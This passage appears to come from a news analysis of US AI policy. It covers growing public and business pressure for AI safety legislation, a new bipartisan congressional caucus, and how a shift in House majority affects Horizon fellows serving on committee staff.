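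Pressure for AI laws now comes from well beyond Open Philanthropy's network. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to require incident reports and to have the power to stop companies from deploying models that could cause a catastrophe, a proposal similar to the licensing that Congress abandoned. Moran, Beyer and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, have started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members from both parties. Far more people are asking for a strong safety law than in 2023, so if Congress passes one in 2027, it will be harder to attribute to a fellow than it would have been then.

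The change of majority will also affect fellows in the middle of their terms, because the party in control hires most committee staff and decides which bills get a vote. A Horizon fellow who joined the Republican side of a House committee in the summer of 2026 will spend the second half of the fellowship year working for the minority, with much less chance of getting a bill through the committee.
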